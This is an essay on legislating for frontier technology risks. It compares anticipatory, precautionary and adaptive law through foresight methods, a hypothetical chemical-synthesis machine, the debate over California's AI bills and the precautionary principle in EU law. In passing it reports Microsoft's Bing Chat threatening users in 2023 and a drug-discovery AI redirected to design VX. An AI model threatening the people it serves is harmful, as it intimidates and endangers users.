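# Foresight as a basis for legislating on frontier technology risks, and how anticipatory law relates to precautionary regulation

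## Three ways for law to meet a risk that has not yet appeared

Anticipatory law is binding legislation based on an assessment of future risk and passed before the harm occurs. Most legislation comes after the harm, as when parliament writes rules for banks after one collapses or for drugs after one injures patients. In *Legislating the Future*, the statistician Dhafer Malouche calls modern legislation "structurally reactive" and proposes that lawmakers reason earlier about risks such as pandemics instead of trying to react faster.

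Precautionary and adaptive regulation, the two rivals to anticipatory law, also address harms that have not yet appeared. Precautionary regulation lets uncertainty about a serious harm justify restriction, and adaptive regulation starts with rules that its makers expect to change as evidence arrives. Foresight, the structured study of possible futures, can inform any of the three approaches, but in anticipatory law it supports a legal duty on someone who has not yet harmed anybody.

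### Why timing is hard

The standard account of the difficulty comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) set out a "dilemma of control", later named the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge gave the car as one example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have warned it about air pollution. By the time a chemist traced Los Angeles smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s, whole cities had grown up around the car.

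Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can reverse cheaply, because he did not expect better prediction to solve the dilemma. He recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and not investing large sums at the start, when nobody knows what fixing a mistake would cost. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work. That omission matters here because his remedy looks much more like adaptive regulation than like a statute built on a forecast.

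The dilemma also applies less widely than its short statement suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, examines separately how much knowledge and how much control regulators had. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, and regulators usually caught up in those cases. With nuclear power and civil aviation, regulators knew little about rare accidents but had strong control, because competent organisations ran the systems and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. Regulators struggled most where science had only just discovered how the harm came about, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. They also struggled where the harm depends on how people behave, as with smartphones and driving, and in loosely bounded fields such as synthetic biology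 and artificial intelligence, where one name covers very different activities. The article concedes that a few decades without disaster may be too short a record to show that a rare catastrophe is under control.

A separate difficulty, known as the pacing problem, is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, by the American law professor Gary Marchant, describes how this leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The causes include slow procedure and laws drafted as if circumstances will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated set of clean-air duties to the ozone limit then in force, although the statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the graduated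 duties no longer made sense, and litigation followed.

Many laws do not need updating when technology changes. Laws against murder apply whatever the weapon, and traffic rules will apply to next year's cars. Rules become outdated mainly when they depend on a technical detail.

Ignorance and delay need different remedies. Passing bills overnight would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would still not know what to put in them. Even with perfect knowledge of the next decade, a legislature could still take six years to act. Foresight helps with the ignorance, and writing the duty in advance helps with the delay. Anticipatory law combines the two, so any error in the foresight is written into the statute.

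### What the foresight methods deliver

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) defines strategic foresight as "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures" to inform decisions. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies.) Foresight includes several methods, which help lawmakers in quite different ways.

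Horizon scanning is the systematic search for weak signals, or small early signs of change, such as an odd laboratory result or a sudden fall in the price of a component. It produces a list of things to watch. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025 and finds that interpreting early signals remains difficult. A scan can put a subject on a committee's agenda, but it offers little support for imposing a legal duty.

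Scenarios are detailed stories about different possible futures. In lawmaking, they are used mainly to test draft bills. Officials ask of each scenario whether the bill would still work if, say, production moved abroad or the price fell by 90%. The British Government Office for Science calls this policy stress-testing. According to its guide, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a team with ready-made scenarios can run a quick version in one day of workshops. The test identifies conditions under which a bill would fail but does not estimate how likely that failure is.

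Expert panels often use the Delphi method, in which specialists answer several rounds of questionnaires, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A variant called the Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement rather than consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI policy in mid-2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part over two rounds, hardly any of them from industry. The panel rated policies for probability and desirability on five-point scales. It tended to rate the policies it found desirable, such as more citizen participation, as improbable, and it broadly agreed that the durability of EU rules would depend more on enforcement than on technical specifics or scope. Legislators can learn from such an exercise how experts reason and where they disagree. The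 ratings deserve less weight, because only 12 people answered both rounds.

A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a set date, such as a 20 percent chance that a machine with a stated capability goes on sale before 2037. Anyone can later check the forecast against what happened, and a series of forecasts gives the forecaster a track record. Sources disagree about whether this counts as foresight. The OECD's *Futures & Foresight*, an online guide for public officials, firmly separates foresight from risk assessment and leaves quantifying probability and impact to the latter. GO-Science warns that most forecasting models assume a fixed system and grow unreliable over longer periods. Malouche, by contrast, wants the legislative process to include probabilistic modelling and Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in.

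The broader meaning of foresight is more useful for legislation. Scenarios can reveal a harm that no forecaster had thought to ask about, but a parliament also needs some idea of how likely the harm is before it imposes burdens on people.

### Reactive, precautionary, adaptive and anticipatory law

In 2016 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on the "Internet of Things", everyday objects with network connections. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) recounts that IBM advised the department to "Wait and see." Privacy advocates asked for legal requirements on the companies.

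The reactive approach is to wait until a risk causes harm. The legislature can then act on evidence of that harm, but the damage may already be serious. The law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, points to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in late 2022 persuaded many regulators that they could no longer leave the sector unregulated.

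Precautionary law removes uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Its weak form only permits protective measures before the science is settled, while strong forms require them or make the developer prove safety. The European Parliament's scientific foresight service, STOA (2018), described the precautionary principle as demanding policy under which "no possible harm will occur", a standard that hardly any technology could meet. Versions in treaties and statutes differ a good deal.

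Adaptive law treats the first set of rules as provisional. Its usual tools include scheduled reviews, sandboxes (supervised trials), and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it.

Anticipatory law starts from an assessment that identifies a harm, how it could come about and roughly when. Older names for the idea include "proactive legislation". *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment*, an American law review article, discusses calls for government to act before a harm has arisen. Congress had already done so when it required cable companies to carry local broadcasters in order to prevent damage to broadcasters that was still only predicted.

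The table gives each of the forward-looking approaches in its pure form.

| | Precautionary | Adaptive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A plausible serious harm that science can neither confirm nor exclude | The arrival of the technology, and after that each new body of evidence | A structured assessment that a harm may arise within a stated period |
| What evidence lawmakers need | Reasonable grounds for concern; in the strongest versions, a bare possibility | Enough for a provisional rule, followed by monitoring data | A documented forecast, scenario study or panel judgement, with its assumptions in the open |
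| Who bears the burden of proof | The developer in strong versions; in weak ones the regulator, at a low standard | The regulator, who must justify each change | The legislature, which must defend the assessment when it passes the law |
| When duties begin | At once | At once, usually light, then heavier or lighter | On a set date or at a threshold; preparatory duties may start earlier |
| How the rule changes | The regulator relaxes it when evidence of safety arrives | By scheduled review, agency order or expiry | By a fresh assessment and amendment, unless the statute provides a quicker route |

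### One device under three statutes

Suppose a company starts selling a desktop machine that makes chemicals from cartridges. The current model can carry out three reaction steps in a row without help, which is enough to make dyes and flavourings, and it has so far harmed nobody. A government panel of chemists believes that a ten-step machine could make lethal poisons, and estimates a 30 percent chance that one will be on sale within ten years.

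From the day it passes, a strong precautionary statute bars anyone from selling or owning the machine without a licence. To get one, the maker must prove that neither this model nor any foreseeable upgrade can produce a substance on a list of poisons. Schools and hobbyists have to wait for that proof. The panel's figure has little effect on the statute, which would read much the same if the chemists had said 3 percent, because the restriction rests on a serious harm that nobody can rule out. A milder act would allow sales but let a regulator restrict them without waiting for proof of harm.

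Under an adaptive statute, sales continue. Makers must register, report accidents and disclose how many steps each new model can perform. A regulator may set safety rules by order and must review them every two years, and the act lapses after six years unless parliament renews it. The act does not mention ten-step machines, because its drafters expect to learn what matters while it is in force.

The anticipatory statute opens with findings that set out the panel's assessment, the harm and the ten-year period. Anyone may buy a three-step machine. From the start, a public laboratory must test every new model and publish its step count. The statute also sets out heavier duties that take effect only when a model reaches eight steps. Makers must then fit a lock that blocks the listed poisons, and sellers must check who is buying. The eight-step trigger leaves some margin below ten, and makers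 have years of notice to design the lock.

If the machine stalls at five steps for the whole ten years, the predicted danger proves to be a false alarm. A sound 30 percent forecast should turn out this way seven times in ten. In that case, the precautionary statute has prevented a decade of use, while the anticipatory one has required little more than laboratory fees and the adaptive one some paperwork. If an eight-step model appears in year four, the anticipatory duties begin without another vote. The adaptive regulator can do as well if it notices the model in time and stands up to a company that by then has many customers.

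The anticipatory statute does worst when the danger comes from a source it did not foresee. A new type of cartridge might let a three-step machine make a poison, and the eight-step threshold would not apply. Accident reports under the adaptive act might reveal the problem early. If the regulator ignored them, that would be a missed warning, the opposite of a false alarm. Precautionary licensing would probably limit the damage by keeping the machines scarce.

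Choosing the threshold is harder than it looks in the example. Chander describes the laws on sidewalk delivery robots that five US states passed in 2017, after lobbying by the robot company Starship. Weight limits ranged from 50 pounds in Virginia to 90 in Ohio. Starship's robot weighed about 40 pounds, and one Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at that state's 80-pound limit by doubling that weight. A competitor's robot weighed more than 80 pounds, too heavy for four of the five states. The parallel is only partial, because these laws were meant to open sidewalks to a new product, not to guard against a distant danger. Still, an early threshold can easily be a guess, and it may benefit the company most involved in drafting the law.

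### Anticipatory governance, and where the categories blur

Anticipatory governance is the wider practice of using foresight in public decisions, and it need not end in legislation. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) divides it into five elements:

- guiding values, which should shape research agendas and design as well as rules
- strategic intelligence, in which governments scan for new technologies, judge how ripe each is for intervention and appraise the possible futures
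- stakeholder engagement, with some care that vocal vested interests do not dominate
- agile regulation
- international cooperation on evidence, norms and standards

Of the framework's five elements, only agile regulation deals mainly with rules. Even there, the framework recommends experiments and repeated review, and suggests complementing rules with non-binding tools such as technical standards and codes of conduct. A government could follow all five elements for years without passing an anticipatory statute. For the desktop machine, it might fund research on locks, train inspectors and agree a voluntary code with the makers. Ahern considers it a misconception that foresight must lead promptly to new regulation; the sensible first response is often to provide money and staff. Conversely, a parliament may pass an anticipatory statute based on a single forecast and do no further foresight.

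Writers do not use these labels consistently. Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017) uses its title phrase for iterative, experimental rulemaking, which is labelled adaptive in the table above. Chander associates precaution with rules that "foresee and forestall" risks, which is close to a definition of anticipatory law. Ahern includes experimentation and learning in anticipatory governance.

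The approaches overlap in substance as well as vocabulary, because one statute can combine all three. An act on the desktop machine could require a licence for cartridges immediately, make the locks depend on the eight-step threshold and require a review every two years. Such an act does not belong to a single type, so a useful comparison with any other law has to be made provision by provision.

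## The argument for turning foresight into statute, and the objections to it

The case for turning foresight into binding law runs in five steps.

1. Some harms are irreversible, or so large that nobody can learn from the first one. The American law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues this for rare catastrophes in general, and the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, for artificial intelligence.
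2. Lawmakers can assess the signs of such harms in advance. Malouche's proposal depends on this premise. So do Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested.
3. Voluntary codes and other soft measures will not bind the people who create the risk. Kolt gives the economic reason, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the technical ones.
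4. The legislature is the right body to act. This premise has only partial defenders. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, explains why agencies left to themselves act too late, and the California report warns against leaving the job to courts.
5. The legislature should therefore pass binding law before the harm occurs.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the benefits of acting early outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that a legislature gives up the option value of waiting when it commits itself before more is known.

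### Harms too large to learn from

In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. Wiener observes that societies can overcome such problems because they learn from experience to act together. He contrasts them with a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people misjudge and mishandle rare catastrophic risks. One cause is the unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and there are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. Another is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not grow with the number of victims. The last is underdeterrence, in which the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain someone whose mistake would do more damage than any court could make them pay for.

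Wiener concludes from this that the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty, makes the best case for anticipatory precaution. Nearly every new product involves uncertainty, so a legislature that treated it as sufficient grounds would have to act on electric scooters as readily as on engineered viruses. But a city can learn most of what it needs to know about scooters from the first few hundred injuries.

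Of the four "anticipatory risks" Malouche names, only climate feedback loops and pandemic spillovers (diseases that cross from animals to people) clearly pass Wiener's test. The other two are algorithmic discrimination and demographic ageing. Discriminatory software harms people one loan or job application at a time, so courts and legislators can learn from the early cases. Ageing is slow and easy to foresee.

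A harm can also be irreversible without being catastrophic. The California report's example is the internet, whose early designers were building for a small, trusted community. A 1976 survey article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Everyone could now see the problem, but the insecure design stayed in place as the internet became commercial. By the time experience had made the problem clear, it was expensive to fix, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The example supports a statute less clearly, because the same early design choices also made a global network possible, and nobody can say with confidence that a security law from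 the 1970s would have left people better off.

Wiener also warns that precaution against one catastrophe can create a risk of another. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) describe a small-scale case in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. California's flammability rule for furniture fabric effectively became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants through American homes.

### What lawmakers can know in advance

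Malouche proposed what he calls Statistically Informed Anticipatory Legislation in the proceedings of Kuwait International Law School's May 2026 conference, *Future Studies in Social, Legal, and Technological Sciences*. He wants legislators to use probabilistic modelling, Bayesian updating and demographic projection before harms become irreversible. He also argues that existing legal doctrine contains anticipatory reasoning that lawyers have not recognised as such.

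With Bayesian updating, a committee could calculate how much new evidence should change its estimate of a risk. Suppose its advisers put the chance that a certain farm virus will start spreading among people within ten years at 10 percent. A laboratory then finds a mutation that would appear in 60 percent of cases where the virus is going to spread and in 20 percent of cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the virus spreads in 100, and 60 of those show the mutation. It does not spread in the other 900, but 180 of those show the mutation too. The virus therefore spreads in 60 of the 240 futures with the mutation, so the probability rises from 10 to 25 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 50 percent. The committee could decide beforehand how high the probability must be for it to act.

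The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers that go into it can be hard to estimate. Statisticians have excellent data on ageing, since everyone who will be 70 in 2050 is already alive, but they have no cases to count for a harm that has never occurred. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection about advanced AI: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Probably the weakest point in the argument for legislating on foresight is that statistical forecasts work best where lawmakers could have learned from experience anyway, and worst on the catastrophes that are the reason for acting early.

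The term "black swan" in Kolt's title points to the same difficulty. The essayist Nassim Taleb used it for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt responds by looking at mechanisms. Bigger models and datasets have repeatedly produced abilities that nobody expected, and people are using AI systems in high-stakes settings although more capable systems are not always more trustworthy. He cites an experiment in which researchers turned a drug-discovery system towards toxicity. In under six hours, it designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. A legislature can learn from such evidence what kind of harm is possible, but little about when it will happen.

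Bommasani and colleagues also argue in the California report that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because physicists could rely on a settled theory of fission, while AI forecasters have no such theory of what the next model will be able to do. Their climate example is better. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possibly melting ice caps, and it considered a 25 percent increase in concentrations by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil's own researchers later modelled the course of warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. However, these successes were picked in hindsight, so they don't show how accurate technology forecasts have been overall.

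In *Law Proofing the Future*, the American law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) makes the fullest case that lawmakers cannot know enough to legislate from foresight. He builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem": the knowledge needed to run a society well is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is tacit, so even they could not write it down. To regulate self-driving cars wisely, Dickinson argues, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, how drivers behave in each town, how much risk each person will tolerate, and how local roads and weather differ. He also notes that after a century of research, scientists still disagree on whether moderate drinking is good for people, and he sees no reason to expect better of laws about generative AI. He warns that "Error becomes law" once a legislature turns its guess into a binding rule.

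This is a strong objection to any law that seeks the best balance among millions of preferences. It has less force against a law meant to prevent mass poisoning, because legislators don't need to know how strongly each citizen would object to being poisoned. Governments also set drinking ages and drink-driving limits without waiting for cardiologists to agree on the effects of alcohol. Most of Dickinson's examples of needless lawmaking (fake countdown timers on shopping sites, deepfakes, defamation by chatbots) concern frequent and survivable harms, for which Wiener's test would also favour waiting. Dickinson's argument about lost benefits is harder to answer, because a forecast of harm doesn't cover the useful products that a restriction will prevent, and nobody can list them.

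A law can also invalidate the forecast it was based on. Stokes (2020), in *Beyond Evidence*, points out that legal texts help produce the futures they then govern, and favours a notion of anticipation that goes beyond measurable probabilities. If the act on desktop chemical machines imposes its heavier duties at eight steps, some makers will stop at seven and look for another way to sell a more powerful product. The panel's estimate of when a ten-step machine would arrive then no longer holds.

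Marchant and Stevens draw a more practical lesson from the limits of prediction. Ordinary risk analysis and the precautionary approach both try to prevent harm, and they argue that governments also need ways to limit the damage when prevention fails. An anticipatory statute can provide some of these, for instance by paying hospitals to stock antidotes. The antidotes would be useful even if the poison came from a source the panel had not considered.

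### Whether voluntary measures are enough

In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) describes soft law as the "new normal" for governing technology. He means informal, collaborative arrangements that people can revise quickly. He argues that soft law fills a gap in governance because agencies are overwhelmed and, in the United States, the First Amendment limits formal regulation of information businesses.

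That may well be an accurate description of what governments can manage, but soft law may still fail to restrain a company with a reason to ignore it. In the desktop-machine example, a lock costs money and mostly protects strangers, so a maker who leaves it out can undercut competitors. Kolt describes the same incentive among AI developers, who have limited reason to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harms spread across society.

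Anderljung and colleagues add three difficulties specific to the most capable AI models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on the market, and models spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. They call industry self-regulation an important first step but think it probably won't be enough. Contributors to the paper included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers may see this as candour from people who knew the work, or as large companies asking for rules that they could afford.

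The premise is most convincing when a single careless firm can cause a disaster that harms outsiders, and weaker when the harm would fall on the firm's own customers, who can leave.

### Agencies, courts and legislatures

In 2016 Wansley asked why American agencies had not regulated three new technologies: fracking (the Environmental Protection Agency), e-cigarettes (the Food and Drug Administration), and self-driving cars (the highway safety agency). His answer combines administrative law with interest-group politics. An agency needs a lot of information to justify a rule, so early on, when the industry is politically weakest, the agency knows too little to act and waits for data. By the time it can justify a rule, the industry has consolidated and gained enough political allies to defeat it.

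The legislature could respond by lowering the bar, and to that extent Wansley supports the fourth premise. But his own remedy would let agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments to learn about its dangers and how to reduce them. The moratorium would protect the public in the meantime and preserve the political opportunity to regulate. He also identifies ways for agencies to do this without a new statute. The scheme suits fracking, where regulators can study a few wells, but is poorly suited to pandemics or runaway AI systems, which nobody can safely stage as experiments.

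Dickinson would rather rely on judges, because the general law of tort, contract and fraud applies to new technologies without amendment. Lying to a customer is fraud whether a salesman does it in person or a company does it through a website. In their joint essay, Dickinson and Frazier argue that lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that legislators could not have anticipated before a product's release. They admit that courts are slow, but consider this an advantage when the alternative is to lock in mistakes.

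The California report cites the Morris worm against this view, arguing that because no rules were made in advance, an "inherently reactive and piecemeal" process of litigation became the default. The case does not fit this argument perfectly, because prosecutors convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a technology-specific statute that Congress had passed two years before the worm. The prosecution, which won the first conviction of its kind, punished one student but left the network as insecure as before. Dickinson uses the same act as a case study of what can go wrong with technology-specific legislation.

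Underdeterrence is a more serious problem for the courts. Damages deter a company only if it would still exist to pay them and somebody would be left to sue. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for at most 1 percent of it, so it will take less care than the risk warrants. Insurance requirements might raise that share, but a legislature would have to enact them. There is a good case for letting the common law deal with everyday harms first, but it can do little in advance about catastrophes. Dickinson and Frazier would accept targeted and temporary statutes on top of the common law where truly novel, systemic risks emerge.

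### Which companies gain from acting early

Dickinson's other main charge is that technology laws protect the largest companies. He argues that regulators who lack expertise get it from the industry, and that the biggest firms recommend standards similar to their existing practices. His example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through their own bill to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson says the result was vague definitions, exceptions that favoured the industry, and compliance costs that large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. The episode shows how a rushed law can favour incumbents, but it is weaker evidence against anticipatory law, because the legislators rushed for fear of losing the ballot vote.

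Waiting to legislate also benefits some firms. Wansley worries that a whole industry will grow too powerful for the public to restrain, and Ahern notes in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* that old rules may favour incumbents while regulators lag behind. Dickinson, by contrast, worries about small competitors shut out by the leading firms. A legislature may have to accept more of one problem to reduce the other.

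The usual compromise is a size threshold that exempts small companies. Dickinson and Frazier object that such thresholds become outdated. Two state AI bills, SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, tied duties to the amount of computation used in training, to cover only the largest models. As computing gets cheaper, many more models meet the threshold than the drafters intended. The California report describes thresholds as imperfect and recommends a way to update both the number and the measure. Updates help newcomers only if the people making them listen to someone other than the leading firms. Otherwise the new thresholds could suit those firms, as the weight limits for delivery robots suited Starship.

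### Foresight that stops short of a statute

Someone who accepts every premise about the danger may still doubt that a statute should come next. Ahern would often start with money and staff instead, and she describes anticipatory governance as "timely but not hasty". She thinks quick policy changes should be rare in a field that is still taking shape.

Her account of crypto-assets shows the limits of this advice. Before 2017, regulators around the world thought the underlying technology was too immature to regulate in financial markets. They realised they were behind when initial coin offerings, in which ventures sold new digital tokens to the public, boomed. In 2023, after FTX had collapsed, the European Union became the first major jurisdiction to adopt rules. Investors suffered painful losses, but the financial system survived and legislators learned from what happened. A six-year gap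 between the first clear signal and the law could be fatal if the risk were a catastrophe of the kind Wiener describes.

Ahern's point therefore shows that experts seeing a risk does not by itself mean a legislature must act now. That depends on how much warning it will have. Money and staff are the better first step if the warning will probably come early enough for the legislature to pass a law in time. If it will probably come too late for that, the law has to be in place beforehand, at least in outline.

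### Binding later majorities

One objection is that when a parliament legislates on the advice of a few dozen experts, later parliaments inherit the rule, though the people who elect them may never have shared the experts' fears. This worry is greater for rare catastrophes, because Wiener finds that the public is less alarmed by them than experts are, whereas it tends to be more alarmed by familiar dangers. An anticipatory statute will therefore often burden voters for the sake of protection they do not feel they need. Public opinion on AI, at least, is more evenly divided. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which the California report cites, 48 percent described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent as optimistic or excited.

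Dickinson and Frazier are right that statutes are "sticky" in practice, even though a later majority can formally repeal them. Businesses reorganise around them, and the people who earn a living from compliance lobby to keep them. A sunset clause puts the burden on those who want the law to continue, but Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will write many.

Inaction also binds later majorities. Voters in 2050 can repeal a bad statute, but they cannot bring back a collapsed ice sheet or easily redesign the internet. Two parliaments could accept the same 30 percent estimate and reasonably choose opposite policies, because they may disagree about how much convenience or growth to give up for safety. This is a good reason to have elected legislators make the choice and publish the assumptions behind it. Even then, if the harm never appears, later voters may be unable to tell whether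 the law prevented it or the forecast was wrong.

### How much evidence AI policy should require

In AI policy, these questions became a dispute about standards of proof, which grew out of SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from such models. In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people sceptical of catastrophic risk.

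That same month, seventeen academics stated the position formally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policy should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard. But they also wanted more research into risks, more transparency from developers and an early-warning system. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears.

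In February 2025 Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence it requires from being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some effects are also harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They complain that five of the seventeen academics had industry ties that the statement did not list. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not weaken the argument for a high standard of proof.

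Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that a lack of knowledge can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of large models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, while Canada, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one.

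By June 2025 the two camps had moved closer. Five of the seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, also worked on the California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues count prediction, modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. They recommend disclosure rules, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of adverse events. These recommendations overlap heavily with the list of fifteen. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill. The camps still disagree about how much proof a legislature needs before it forbids something, though on that question Casper and colleagues had already conceded that ignorance can justify delay.

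The agreement on process rules depends on the belief that they cost little. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration threshold practically negligible, since at worst a few companies would fill in forms not intended for them. Dickinson and Frazier cite a discouraging precedent in American environmental law, under which a single impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and government auditors have found little information on whether the statements are worth the expense. They also argue that audits and disclosures achieve little unless the state pays for people who can evaluate them.

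## The precautionary principle in treaties, statutes and courts

The precautionary principle began as a principle of foresight. Its German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from *Vorsorge*, which means both looking ahead and making provision. West Germany's Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, a clean-air statute, required operators of licensed plants to take *Vorsorge* against harmful effects on the environment, above all by cutting emissions as far as current technology allowed. Authorities could require a plant to install a filter without first proving that its emissions were killing a particular forest.

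The United Nations General Assembly included the idea of precaution in the World Charter for Nature in 1982. The best-known text came ten years later, when governments adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under its Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle is weaker than its reputation, because a government can still decline to act if the measure costs too much or the damage would not be serious, and the text leaves open who has to prove what.

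The Maastricht Treaty, signed the same year, made the principle a basis of European environmental policy. Neither that treaty nor the current one defines it. In 1999 the member states' ministers asked for clear guidelines, and the European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

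Under the guidelines, an authority may invoke the principle once it has identified a potentially harmful effect and scientists have evaluated the data but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. What to do next is a political decision, and the options include doing nothing, funding research and warning the public. Any restriction must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. It must also be based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review. The Commission adds that a total ban will sometimes be excessive and sometimes be the only possible response.

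EU statutes differ widely in how strictly they apply the principle. The General Food Law of 2002 lets authorities take provisional measures when an assessment identifies possible harm to health but scientists remain uncertain. The pesticides regulation of 2009 goes further, banning the sale of any product until the applicant has shown that it does not harm human health.

### From permission to prohibition

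One study found 14 formulations of the principle in treaties and declarations, according to the encyclopedia article *Precautionary Principle*. In 2002 the American law professor Richard Stewart reduced the variety to four basic versions, which make very different demands on a regulator:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty does not by itself rule out regulating an activity that might do significant harm. The regulator may act but does not have to. A ministry that did nothing about the desktop chemical machine would be complying.
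- Margin of safety: the regulator must set limits below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. It needs something to measure, such as a dose. If chemists expect danger at ten reaction steps, it might cap machines at seven.
- Best available technology: whoever runs the activity must use the best available means of reducing the possible harm, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk. The regulator has to know what safeguards exist, but not how large the danger is. Every machine would need a lock now.
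- Prohibition: the regulator must forbid the activity until its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

Principle 15 is a non-preclusion text, the German act of 1974 comes closest to the best-technology version, and the pesticides regulation is structured as a prohibition. Only the best-technology and prohibitory versions shift the burden of proof to the person proposing the activity, although Pariotti (2010), in *Law, Uncertainty and Emerging Technologies*, writes that every definition does. She herself notes that the Commission limits a general shift to products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and food additives.

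### Antibiotics in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew permission for farmers to feed four antibiotics to animals as growth promoters. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made and farmers had used for some thirty years. It is related to drugs that doctors wanted to keep in reserve against bacteria resistant to other treatments. The Council feared that gut bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and then spread to people or pass on their resistance genes. Pfizer sued. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, and the court ruled against the company in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council of the European Union* (2002).

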